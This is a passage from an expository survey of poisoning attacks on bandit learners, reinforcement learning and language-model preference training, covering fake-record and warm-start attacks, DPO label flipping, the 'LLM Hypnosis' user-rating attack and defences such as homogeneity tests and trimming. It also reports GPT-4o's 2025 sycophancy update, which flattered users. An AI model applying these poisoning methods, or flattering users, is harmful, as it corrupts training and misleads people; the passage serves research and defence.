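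An attack that alters the details the learner sees is partly an evasion attack, because the altered input misleads the learner in that same round. The damage that Telikani and Gandomi can guarantee grows only in proportion to the number of attacked rounds. In the UCB simulation by Jun and colleagues, by contrast, a single altered reward determined the learner's choice in nearly all of 10 million rounds.

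### Tampering with the model that gives the scores

Some developers use bandits to find the best of several image generators without testing them all equally often. Each generator is an arm, and the reward is a score from a separate reward model, which developers often download from a public site. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who slightly alters this model's weights before the bandit runs on a stored log of images. The attacker can read the log but can't change it.

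In the simplest case, the reward model is a weighted sum of an image's d features. To make UCB choose a particular arm in a particular round, the attacker must make that arm's value exceed every other arm's, and each of these conditions is linear in his changes to the weights. Controlling every choice over T rounds with K arms takes (T − K)(K − 1) conditions, and Hosseini and colleagues proved that a solution almost certainly exists if d is larger than that. For 3 arms and 100 rounds, 195 features are enough, and even a small image has more pixels.

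More features also make the attack harder to notice. For a fixed number of rounds, the change the attacker must make to the weights, measured as the square root of the summed squares, shrinks roughly like 1/√d, where d is the number of features. The average of a few images differs slightly, by chance, from the generator's true average in every feature. If the attacker lines up his changes with these differences, the effects of the changes add up, much as tiny changes to many pixels do in an attack on an image classifier.

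Hosseini and colleagues tested their attack on two widely used reward models, with images that five generators had made from 30 prompts. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time for about 80% of the prompts. In a separate test, random changes to a reward model had almost no effect. On artificial data, the attack also defeated the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, which tolerates a limited amount of corruption. In this attack, the altered model produces every reward, so none of the data is clean.

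The attack is tailored to the order in which the learner sees the images. Shuffling half of the log beforehand made the attack much less successful but did not stop it completely.

### Attacking without watching the learner

The live attacks of 2018 are expensive in the corruption model, because an attacker who can't see the learner's choice has to alter the better arm's reward in every round. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, found a much cheaper way, which concentrates all the changes at the start:

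1. The attacker sets every arm's reward to 0. The learner finds all the arms equally bad, so it keeps trying each of them and collects many zeros for the best one.
2. He then sets the target's reward to 1 and leaves the others at 0, and the learner moves to the target.
3. After that he does nothing.

Xu and colleagues simulated this with two arms, a better one with a mean reward of 0.9 and a target with a mean reward of 0.8. A first phase of 34 rounds and a second of 66 were enough to make UCB choose the target almost all the time over 50,000 rounds.

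A short calculation shows why 34 rounds are enough. This version of UCB adds √(log T / N) to an arm's average, where T is the total number of rounds and N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. The first phase gives each arm about 17 zeros, so the better arm's value is 0 + √(10.8/17), or 0.798. The target's average later settles near its true mean of 0.8, so apart from random fluctuations its value stays above 0.798 and the learner does not go back to the better arm.

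In general, the attacker has to give each rival arm about log T/μ² zeros, where μ is the target's mean, so it has to corrupt on the order of K·log T/μ² rounds. If μ were 0.1, it would have to give each rival about 1,080 zeros instead of 17.

The same 100 rounds were enough against Thompson sampling, and 300 against epsilon-greedy, so random choices did not protect these learners. All three choose arms using only each arm's average and number of pulls, and a burst of false data at the start distorts both. Exp3 works differently and resists the attack. Its guarantee covers the recorded rewards, and if only a few hundred of 50,000 rounds have false rewards, the recorded totals are close to the real ones.

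### A test for tampering

A learner can also check its own records for signs of an attack. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposed a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all the rewards from an arm could have come from one fixed distribution. After every pull, the learner draws an interval around the arm's average, using the same formula for β(N) as the attacker of Jun and colleagues. If nobody has tampered with the rewards, all of an arm's intervals should contain its true mean, so the learner raises an alarm if they have no point in common. The chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

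The 2018 attack on UCB leaves each arm's first reward unchanged and then pushes the average down, which is the sort of change this test detects. Suppose article A's first recorded reward is 0.62. With two arms, a noise level of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.93. Later intervals are much narrower, so the attacker can't hold A's average below 0.31 for long without triggering an alarm. The attacker can still succeed if the target, article B, has a mean of 0.4.

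If A's first reward had been 0.75, the limit would be 0.44, which is above B's mean. The attacker would then either fail or reveal himself. If the rewards are normally distributed and A's true mean is 0.6, the first reward is high enough to stop him about 13% of the time.

In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the attack of Jun and colleagues with high probability. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids detection. The attacker lowers the first reward from a rival arm and subtracts the same amount from every later one, so that the arm's recorded rewards are consistent with each other. He can't do this with the arm that the learner pulls first, because he doesn't yet know what counts as a low reward. His success against UCB or epsilon-greedy therefore depends partly on that arm's first reward, which nobody controls. When he succeeds, the total change to the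 rewards is still of order log T.

The test can't detect a false reward that never changes. If all rewards on a site lie between 0 and 1, an attacker present from the first round knows that 0 is a low reward and can record it for every rival every time. The intervals will then all contain 0. The test also assumes that the true means stay fixed, so readers losing interest in an old article could cause a false alarm.

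### Linear bandits that resist attack

Lowering A's rewards doesn't affect the learner's estimates for the other arms in an ordinary bandit, but it does in a linear bandit, where the learner predicts every arm's reward, x·θ, from the same estimate of θ. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, proved that this sometimes makes it impossible for an attack to succeed with only small total changes to the rewards.

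In their example there are three options with two features each, and the true θ is (1, 1):

| Option | Features | True reward | Predicted reward if the learner believes θ = (a, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| First rival | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + a |
| Second rival | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − a |

The attacker wants the learner to choose the target in nearly every round, while changing the rewards by a total that is small compared with T. If the attack succeeded, nearly all the data would be genuine rewards from the target, and the learner would estimate the second number in θ as 1. The attacker could still distort the first number, a. Making a negative lowers the first rival's predicted reward but raises the second's by the same amount, so the two predictions always add up to 4. At least one of them is therefore 2 or more, while the target's is only 1, so LinUCB would stop choosing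 the target.

The attack fails because the point halfway between the two rivals, (0, 2), lies in the same direction as the target and is twice as far out. Its predicted reward is therefore always twice the target's, and at least one rival's predicted reward must be at least as high as the halfway point's. Without the second rival, the attack would work. For example, setting a = −2 makes the first rival's predicted reward 0, below the target's 1.

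Wang and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. The attacker needs a false θ, within the allowed size, that gives the target arm its true reward and every other arm a lower one. If such a θ exists, the attacker can steer any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, using total reward changes that also grow more slowly than T. If none exists, the attacker can't do this to LinUCB. A standard solver can check the condition. Ordinary bandits can always be attacked, because each arm has its own feature and the attacker can lower one arm's reward without raising another's.

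An operator can't rely on this protection, because it depends on which options are available and which one the attacker wants to promote. It also doesn't apply to a site that fits a separate θ for every article, like the one Ma and colleagues attacked.

### Why a few fake reviews last so long

Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied attackers with fake accounts and required every fake reward to lie within the range that the site accepts. The learner treats a fake record like any other, so the record changes both the arm's average reward and the learner's count of how many times it has tried the arm.

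The attack relies on how slowly UCB's bonus grows. Suppose that fake records have brought article A's average down to 0.15 below article B's, and that the noise level σ is 0.1. The learner returns to A only if A's bonus makes up the difference, which requires

0.3·√(log t / N) > 0.15, or t > e^(N/4),

where t is the round and N is the number of records for A. As long as the learner doesn't choose A, N stays the same, and only the logarithm of t can raise the bonus:

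| Records for A (N) | Earliest round in which the learner can return to A |
|---|---|
| 20 | 148 |
| 40 | about 22,000 |
| 60 | about 3.3 million |
| 80 | about 485 million |

Every 20 additional records multiply the waiting time by 148. In general, if the attacker keeps the rival's average at least 3σδ₀ below the target's, the learner can't return to the rival before round exp(N·δ₀²).

On a site that will run for a million rounds, the attacker waits until the learner has shown A 56 times. If A's average is then 0.6 and B's mean is 0.4, 79 fake visits with a reward of 0 lower A's average to 0.25. A single record of −19.35 would lower the average as much, but the site would reject it. The 79 fake visits also count as showings, which reduces A's bonus further.

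This calculation assumes that the attacker knows B's mean. In practice he has to estimate it, and to allow for error he must push A's average lower by adding more fake records. The attack also requires B's mean to be well above the lowest possible reward. Adding zeros can bring A's average close to 0 but never below it, so they can't make A look clearly worse than an article that nobody reads.

Zeng and colleagues measure the attack cost by adding up how far each fake reward is from the arm's true mean. The total is about 47 for the 79 fake visits, and it grows like K·log T when the margin between the arms is fixed. They also give a lower figure of order √log T, but as with Zuo's attack, it can't be achieved when rewards have a fixed range.

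A sudden burst of bad reviews might attract attention, so in another version of the attack, the attacker adds only a few records at a time and pauses between batches. Each batch keeps the rival out of use long enough for the attacker to add the next. Zeng and colleagues tested this on film ratings from the MovieLens website, with ten films, 100,000 rounds and at most five fake records at a time. After an early period of exploration, UCB chose the target film in nearly every round.

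### Fake records that have to outlast the attacker

In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026), Zeng and colleagues restricted the attacker further. He can add fake records to the log used to warm-start the learner, but he can do nothing after launch. He wants UCB to choose the target in every round after launch, and the attack is measured by the number of fake records he adds.

Genuine feedback gradually dilutes any advantage the attacker gives the target. Suppose nobody ever clicks on the target article, and the attacker adds 10,000 fake clicks. The article's recorded click rate starts near 100% but falls to 10% after 90,000 genuine showings and to 1% after 990,000. Fake records against a rival keep their full effect, because the learner never shows the rival and so never collects genuine data about it.

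When rewards range from 0 to 1 and the target's true mean is close to 0, the attacker chooses a level ρ and makes sure that the target's average is still about that high in round T. This takes about ρT fake records with a reward of 1. He also gives every rival enough zeros to keep its bonus below ρ until the end, which takes about 9σ²·log T/ρ² records each. With K − 1 rivals, the total is

ρT + 9σ²(K − 1)·log T / ρ².

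For ten articles, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, three choices of ρ give these numbers of fake records:

| Level ρ | For the target | For the nine rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 50,000 | 111,900 | 161,900 |
| 0.082 | 82,400 | 41,200 | 123,600 |
| 0.150 | 150,000 | 12,400 | 162,400 |

The middle row is the cheapest choice. It takes about 124,000 fake records, or 12% of the million rounds. In general, the smallest total is

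3·(9σ²(K − 1)·T²·log T / 4)^(1/3),

which is of order T^(2/3)·(K·log T)^(1/3). Over a billion rounds, the share would fall to 1.4%, but that is still about 14 million fake records.

The smallest attack puts two thirds of its records on the target. Raising ρ by 1% adds 1% to the number of records needed to promote the target and cuts the number needed to suppress the rivals by about 2%. The two effects balance when the target's share is twice the rivals'. Zeng and colleagues proved that, for a target near the lowest reward and a large T, no successful attack on UCB can use substantially fewer records, and that any attack close to this minimum must split its records in about the same way. The best attack they found on Thompson sampling has the same split. Their attack on epsilon-greedy puts half its records on the target, because epsilon-greedy keeps exploring at random no matter how many zeros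 the rivals have.

A target with a higher mean is far easier to promote. If the attacker knows that the target's mean is 0.5, he can rely on genuine rewards to keep its average up, and he needs only enough fake zeros to hold the other arms' averages below it. In the same example, that takes about 1,100 fake records, and the number grows like K·log T.

But the attacker may not know the target's mean that well. The method starts from a cautious estimate, the average in the genuine log minus an allowance for error. With ten articles, five genuine records for each and δ = 0.05, the allowance is almost 2, nearly twice the range of rewards. The cautious estimate is then 0 even for a popular article, and the attacker needs the full 124,000 records unless he has better information from elsewhere.

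### Promoting an unpopular film

Zeng and colleagues tested the warm-start attack on MovieLens ratings, counting four stars or more as a reward of 1 and anything less as 0. The target was the film *Glitter*, which got four stars or more in only 11 of its 669 ratings. Its rivals were the films with the most ratings. In every run, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch.

They compared this with a live attacker who replaces every reward from a rival film with 0. After a million rounds, the learner was still choosing other films nearly half the time, so this attacker had to alter almost 500,000 rewards. The zeros put *Glitter* only 0.016 ahead of its rivals, and UCB needs about 50,000 pulls of each rival to detect such a small difference. Adding good ratings for *Glitter* creates a much larger gap.

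The test is also less realistic in the size of its genuine log, which had 50 ratings, five for each of ten films. By the formula, the attacker would add about 2,500 times as many. An operator would almost certainly notice that and could stop the attack by discarding the whole log, losing only 50 genuine ratings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their learner trusts the whole log and that their results assume few genuine records. A longer genuine log makes the averages harder to shift, but it also reduces the rivals' bonuses, which helps the attacker. They leave open which effect is stronger.

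Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which He, Hollenbeck and others observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers for their own products through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in return for a five-star review, and sometimes also paid a commission. This fits the finding that an efficient attacker spends much of his effort on the target, but the sellers may simply have wanted to persuade shoppers directly. The study does not show that anyone has steered a bandit learner this way. If each review cost a seller $10, the 82,400 favourable records in the example would cost more than $800,000. Fake clicks are probably much cheaper, so a learner that relies on clicks may be easier to attack.

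## Poisoned rewards and preferences in reinforcement learning and language models, from 2019

In the basic bandit problem, showing article A now has no effect on what the site can show next. In reinforcement learning, an action can also change the learner's situation, called its state. For example, a robot that turns left in a maze loses a little time and ends up somewhere else. The learner has to find a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and the attacker tries to make it learn a policy he has chosen, called the target policy.

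Since an action affects later rewards too, the learner judges it by its Q-value:

Q(s, a) = (reward for action a in state s) + γ · (value of the next state).

The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### Changing stored rewards

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied a learner that works from a stored log. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner estimates from the log what each action does and what it pays, then computes the best policy. The attacker knows the log and the learning method, and looks for the smallest change to the rewards that gives, in every state s,

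Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a,

where ε is a small margin. This resembles the condition for poisoning a bandit's log, with Q-values in place of average rewards. It is also linear in the rewards, so a standard solver finds the best attack.

In their simplest example there are two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Always staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1 between the Q-values. If the log has one record for each action in each state, the best attack swaps the rewards, so that moving gives 1 and staying gives 0. The Q-values are then 10 for moving and 9 for staying.

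Ma and colleagues proved that such an attack exists for every target policy, provided that the log covers every action in every state and the attacker can change rewards without limit. The summed change to the rewards is between

½(1 − γ)·G·n and ½(1 + γ)·G·T.

Here G is the largest shortfall in the target action's Q-value across all states, including the margin, T is the number of records, and n is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. In the example, G is 2 and the attack's cost is 4, which lies between the limits of 0.1 and 7.6. As with other stored datasets, the minimum cost rises when every action has more genuine records.

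In a simulation with 400 records, the attack made a vehicle head for a different destination. The changes were only 0.6% of the original rewards, measured by the effort ratio. An attacker can also leave the rewards alone and falsify the recorded next states, so that the learner plans with a wrong model of its surroundings. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) did this in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*.

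### Luring a live learner

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked a learner that updates a table of Q-values after every action. The attacker sees the table and can change each reward by at most b.

Adding b to every reward raises a Q-value by b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). The attacker can raise the target action's Q-value by at most this amount and lower a rival's by at most the same amount. If the target action's Q-value is more than 2b/(1 − γ) below a rival's in some state, the attacker can't enforce the target policy in the long run.

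Their example is a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. With γ = 0.9, heading for the goal from there is worth 0.385, and hitting the wall once first is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247. The gap is about 0.14, so the attack must fail if b is below about 0.007. Zhang and colleagues proved that it can succeed if b is above 0.132, and in their tests 0.1 was enough. They suggest designing rewards so that the best action in each state is worth much more than the others.

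The attacker's speed depends on whether he reacts to the learner. If he fixes in advance how much to add to the reward for each state and action, he has to wait until the learner happens to reach the states he cares about. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker first rewards the learner for heading towards one of those states, teaches it the target action there, and then leads it to the next. If there are only a few such states, the number of steps grows polynomially.

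In the five-position example, the learner lacked the target policy for 9,430 of 100,000 steps under a fixed attack with b = 0.2, but for only about 30 steps under an adaptive attack with b = 1. The larger limit accounts for part of this difference, and at b = 0.1 adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

Both attackers know the environment and the learning method. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with neither and provably comes close to the best attack possible with both. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made deep networks learn bad policies by altering rewards in a small fraction of training steps, also without knowing the algorithm or how the environment worked.

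### Environments that resist attack

Some linear bandits resist reward poisoning because lowering one option's predicted reward raises another's. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extended this result to reinforcement learning problems in which rewards and movements between states are linear in a set of features. The attacker needs a false reward function that leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged and makes every departure from it look worse, in all the states that the policy visits. A solver can check whether such a function exists. If it does, the attacker can steer any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes towards the target policy, and the total change to the rewards also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it doesn't, this attack fails against at least one standard learner.

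Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the check on three simulated control tasks, including a running robot. They fitted linear approximations to each task and attacked learners in 100 that the check classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacks succeeded in at least 97% of the vulnerable approximations and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. But the fitting is partly random, and the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another, so the check is a poor guide to the safety of the original task.

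### From rewards to comparisons

*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) describes a dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options each round and finds out only which one won, with no numerical reward. An attacker can reverse the result but can't exaggerate it. If 60 of 100 visitors prefer headline A to headline B, the attacker has to reverse 11 results to put B ahead by 51 to 49.

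*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) considers an adversary who sees the chosen pair and the genuine result before deciding whether to reverse that result, as in the attack model for ordinary bandits. One of its test attackers reverses a result only if the truly better option won, so it doesn't waste changes on results that were already misleading.

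Developers of language models use the same kind of signal. People compare two answers to a prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

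Here w is the winning answer and l is the losing one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser.

A dueling bandit chooses each pair to compare after seeing the previous result. Preference training is usually a form of batch learning, because developers collect a large set of comparisons before training on them.

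### Which preferences to flip

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who reverses some of the stored comparisons so that DPO produces a model of the attacker's choosing. They assumed a model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features.

Their attack relies on the fact that reversing a comparison shifts the gradient of the loss by βv, whatever the model's current parameters are. Here v is the winner's features minus the loser's. For example, if β is 1, the gradient shifts by v both when σ is 0.8 (from −0.2v to 0.8v) and when σ is 0.5 (from −0.5v to 0.5v).

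The attacker can therefore choose which comparisons to flip without simulating training. He computes the gradient g of the clean loss at his target model and looks for flips whose shifts add up to −g. The gradient at the target is then zero, so training ends there. For example, if −g is (1.0, 0.5) and three comparisons have the shifts (0.6, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.3), he flips the first two.

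This search covers thousands of comparisons and is NP-hard in general. Yang and colleagues designed one method that looks for the smallest set of flips and a faster one that repeatedly picks the comparison whose shift best matches the shift still needed. They proved that the faster method finds the right flips if there are few of them, the shifts have similar lengths, and no two shifts point in nearly the same or opposite directions.

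They also proved that an exact attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, since no flip shifts the gradient by more than 2β. If g has length 40 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 200 flips. Apart from a penalty term, g is a sum over all comparisons, so ten times as much similar data raises the minimum about tenfold.

In a test on 50 real comparisons, the researchers built the target by flipping seven of them, so they knew a solution existed. Both methods found exactly those seven. The attacked model's answer probabilities were about 0.012 from the target's and 0.224 from the clean model's. This confirms the mathematics for a simple model, but a test on 50 comparisons provides little evidence about attacks on a full language model, where the gradient shift generally depends on the current parameters. The attacker also has to know the features.

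A defender can use the same shifts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the K comparisons with the longest shifts before training. The length of a shift doesn't depend on which answer won, so the attacker can't disguise it by flipping the label. If he flipped at most K of the N comparisons, those that remain can change the average gradient by at most

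K · (longest remaining shift) / (N − K).

The defence adds an error of its own, because it also removes genuine comparisons.

The researchers tested the defence under deliberately harsh conditions, with 30% of the labels flipped in 160,000 comparisons. In the ideal case for the defence, the attacker had flipped the comparisons with the longest shifts, which are the ones that trimming removes. Trimming then reduced the distance from a cleanly trained model from 0.155 to 0.018. Against the targeted attack, the distance fell only from 0.130 to 0.118, with both versions using the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. When there are few flips, removing good data can do more harm than the attack.

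### An attacker who can only rate answers

An attacker may not need access to the stored comparisons. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is an ordinary chatbot user who writes prompts and rates the answers. He words his prompts so that the model sometimes gives a true statement and sometimes a false one, then rewards the false one. The model has to give both because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears, and reinforcing one that always appears has little effect.

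Hillel and colleagues simulated this with training sets that were mostly ordinary feedback, using KTO, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. To find an upper limit, they first let the attacker write records directly into a set of 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, falling from 63.2% to 62.9%.

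The ordinary user had less success. The table gives the results with the same size of training set and share of poison:

| Poisoned content | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Back to the original answer |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Back to the original answer |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The 65% came from prompts that also included the question the attacker was targeting. Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a figure near 50% may mean only that the model no longer favored either one. For the animal and the financial news, the open-ended answers stayed the same even when 40% of the training set was poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. The code attack may have worked better because the model could already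 write the insecure version, and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

When the model was trained with DPO instead of KTO, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but the multiple-choice figure is far lower.

The main results are for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers cross-checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. They used GPT-5 only to check that the prompts could get a model to make the false statement, which GPT-5 did 43% of the time. They didn't attack a commercial service, which might filter its feedback.

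For the financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time, which fits the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. However, Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nika and others that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a preference dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. Both findings can hold if the clean data differ, because an attacker has to outweigh clean comparisons that bear directly on the target, while ordinary ratings on unrelated topics contain little evidence against one invented headline.

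### Between a bandit and a dataset

An attack through ratings has features of both bandit poisoning and dataset poisoning:

| | Live bandit | User ratings | Stored comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the scored item | The learner's own choice | The model's own answer | Answers already in the dataset |
| What the attacker supplies | A false reward | A prompt and a false rating | A reversed result |
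| Update | After each round | Later, in a batch | Once, on the whole dataset |

As in the bandit attack of Jun and colleagues, the attacker can score an action only after the learner takes it. But he also writes the prompt, so he can bring up the same subject as often as he likes, whereas the bandit attacker can't choose which arm the learner pulls.

An attacker can mislead a bandit with few false rewards because the bandit soon stops choosing an arm that looks bad. A chatbot that updates in batches, by contrast, behaves the same way until the next training run, however many false ratings arrive, and other users keep rating its answers. After an update, it might give the true answer less often and so collect fewer good ratings for it. Hillel and colleagues didn't test whether this effect builds up over repeated updates. Users could also mark the new false answer as bad, which would work against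 the attacker.

### Feedback in deployed chatbots

User ratings contributed to a large change in a commercial chatbot in 2025, though no attacker was involved. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

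The usual tests had not revealed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

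The episode confirms that public ratings can reach the training of a major model and that harmful changes can pass pre-release tests. It doesn't show that one person could have caused those changes. OpenAI changed several things at once, and many users' ratings may have pushed in the same direction. A lone attacker's ratings would be a tiny share of the total, and limiting how much training data any small group can supply, as Bursztein recommended for spam filters, would reduce that share further.

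Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a real-world example of the threat. Shortly after its release in 2016, a group of Twitter users deliberately taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether Tay learned from rewards or simply from what people wrote to it.
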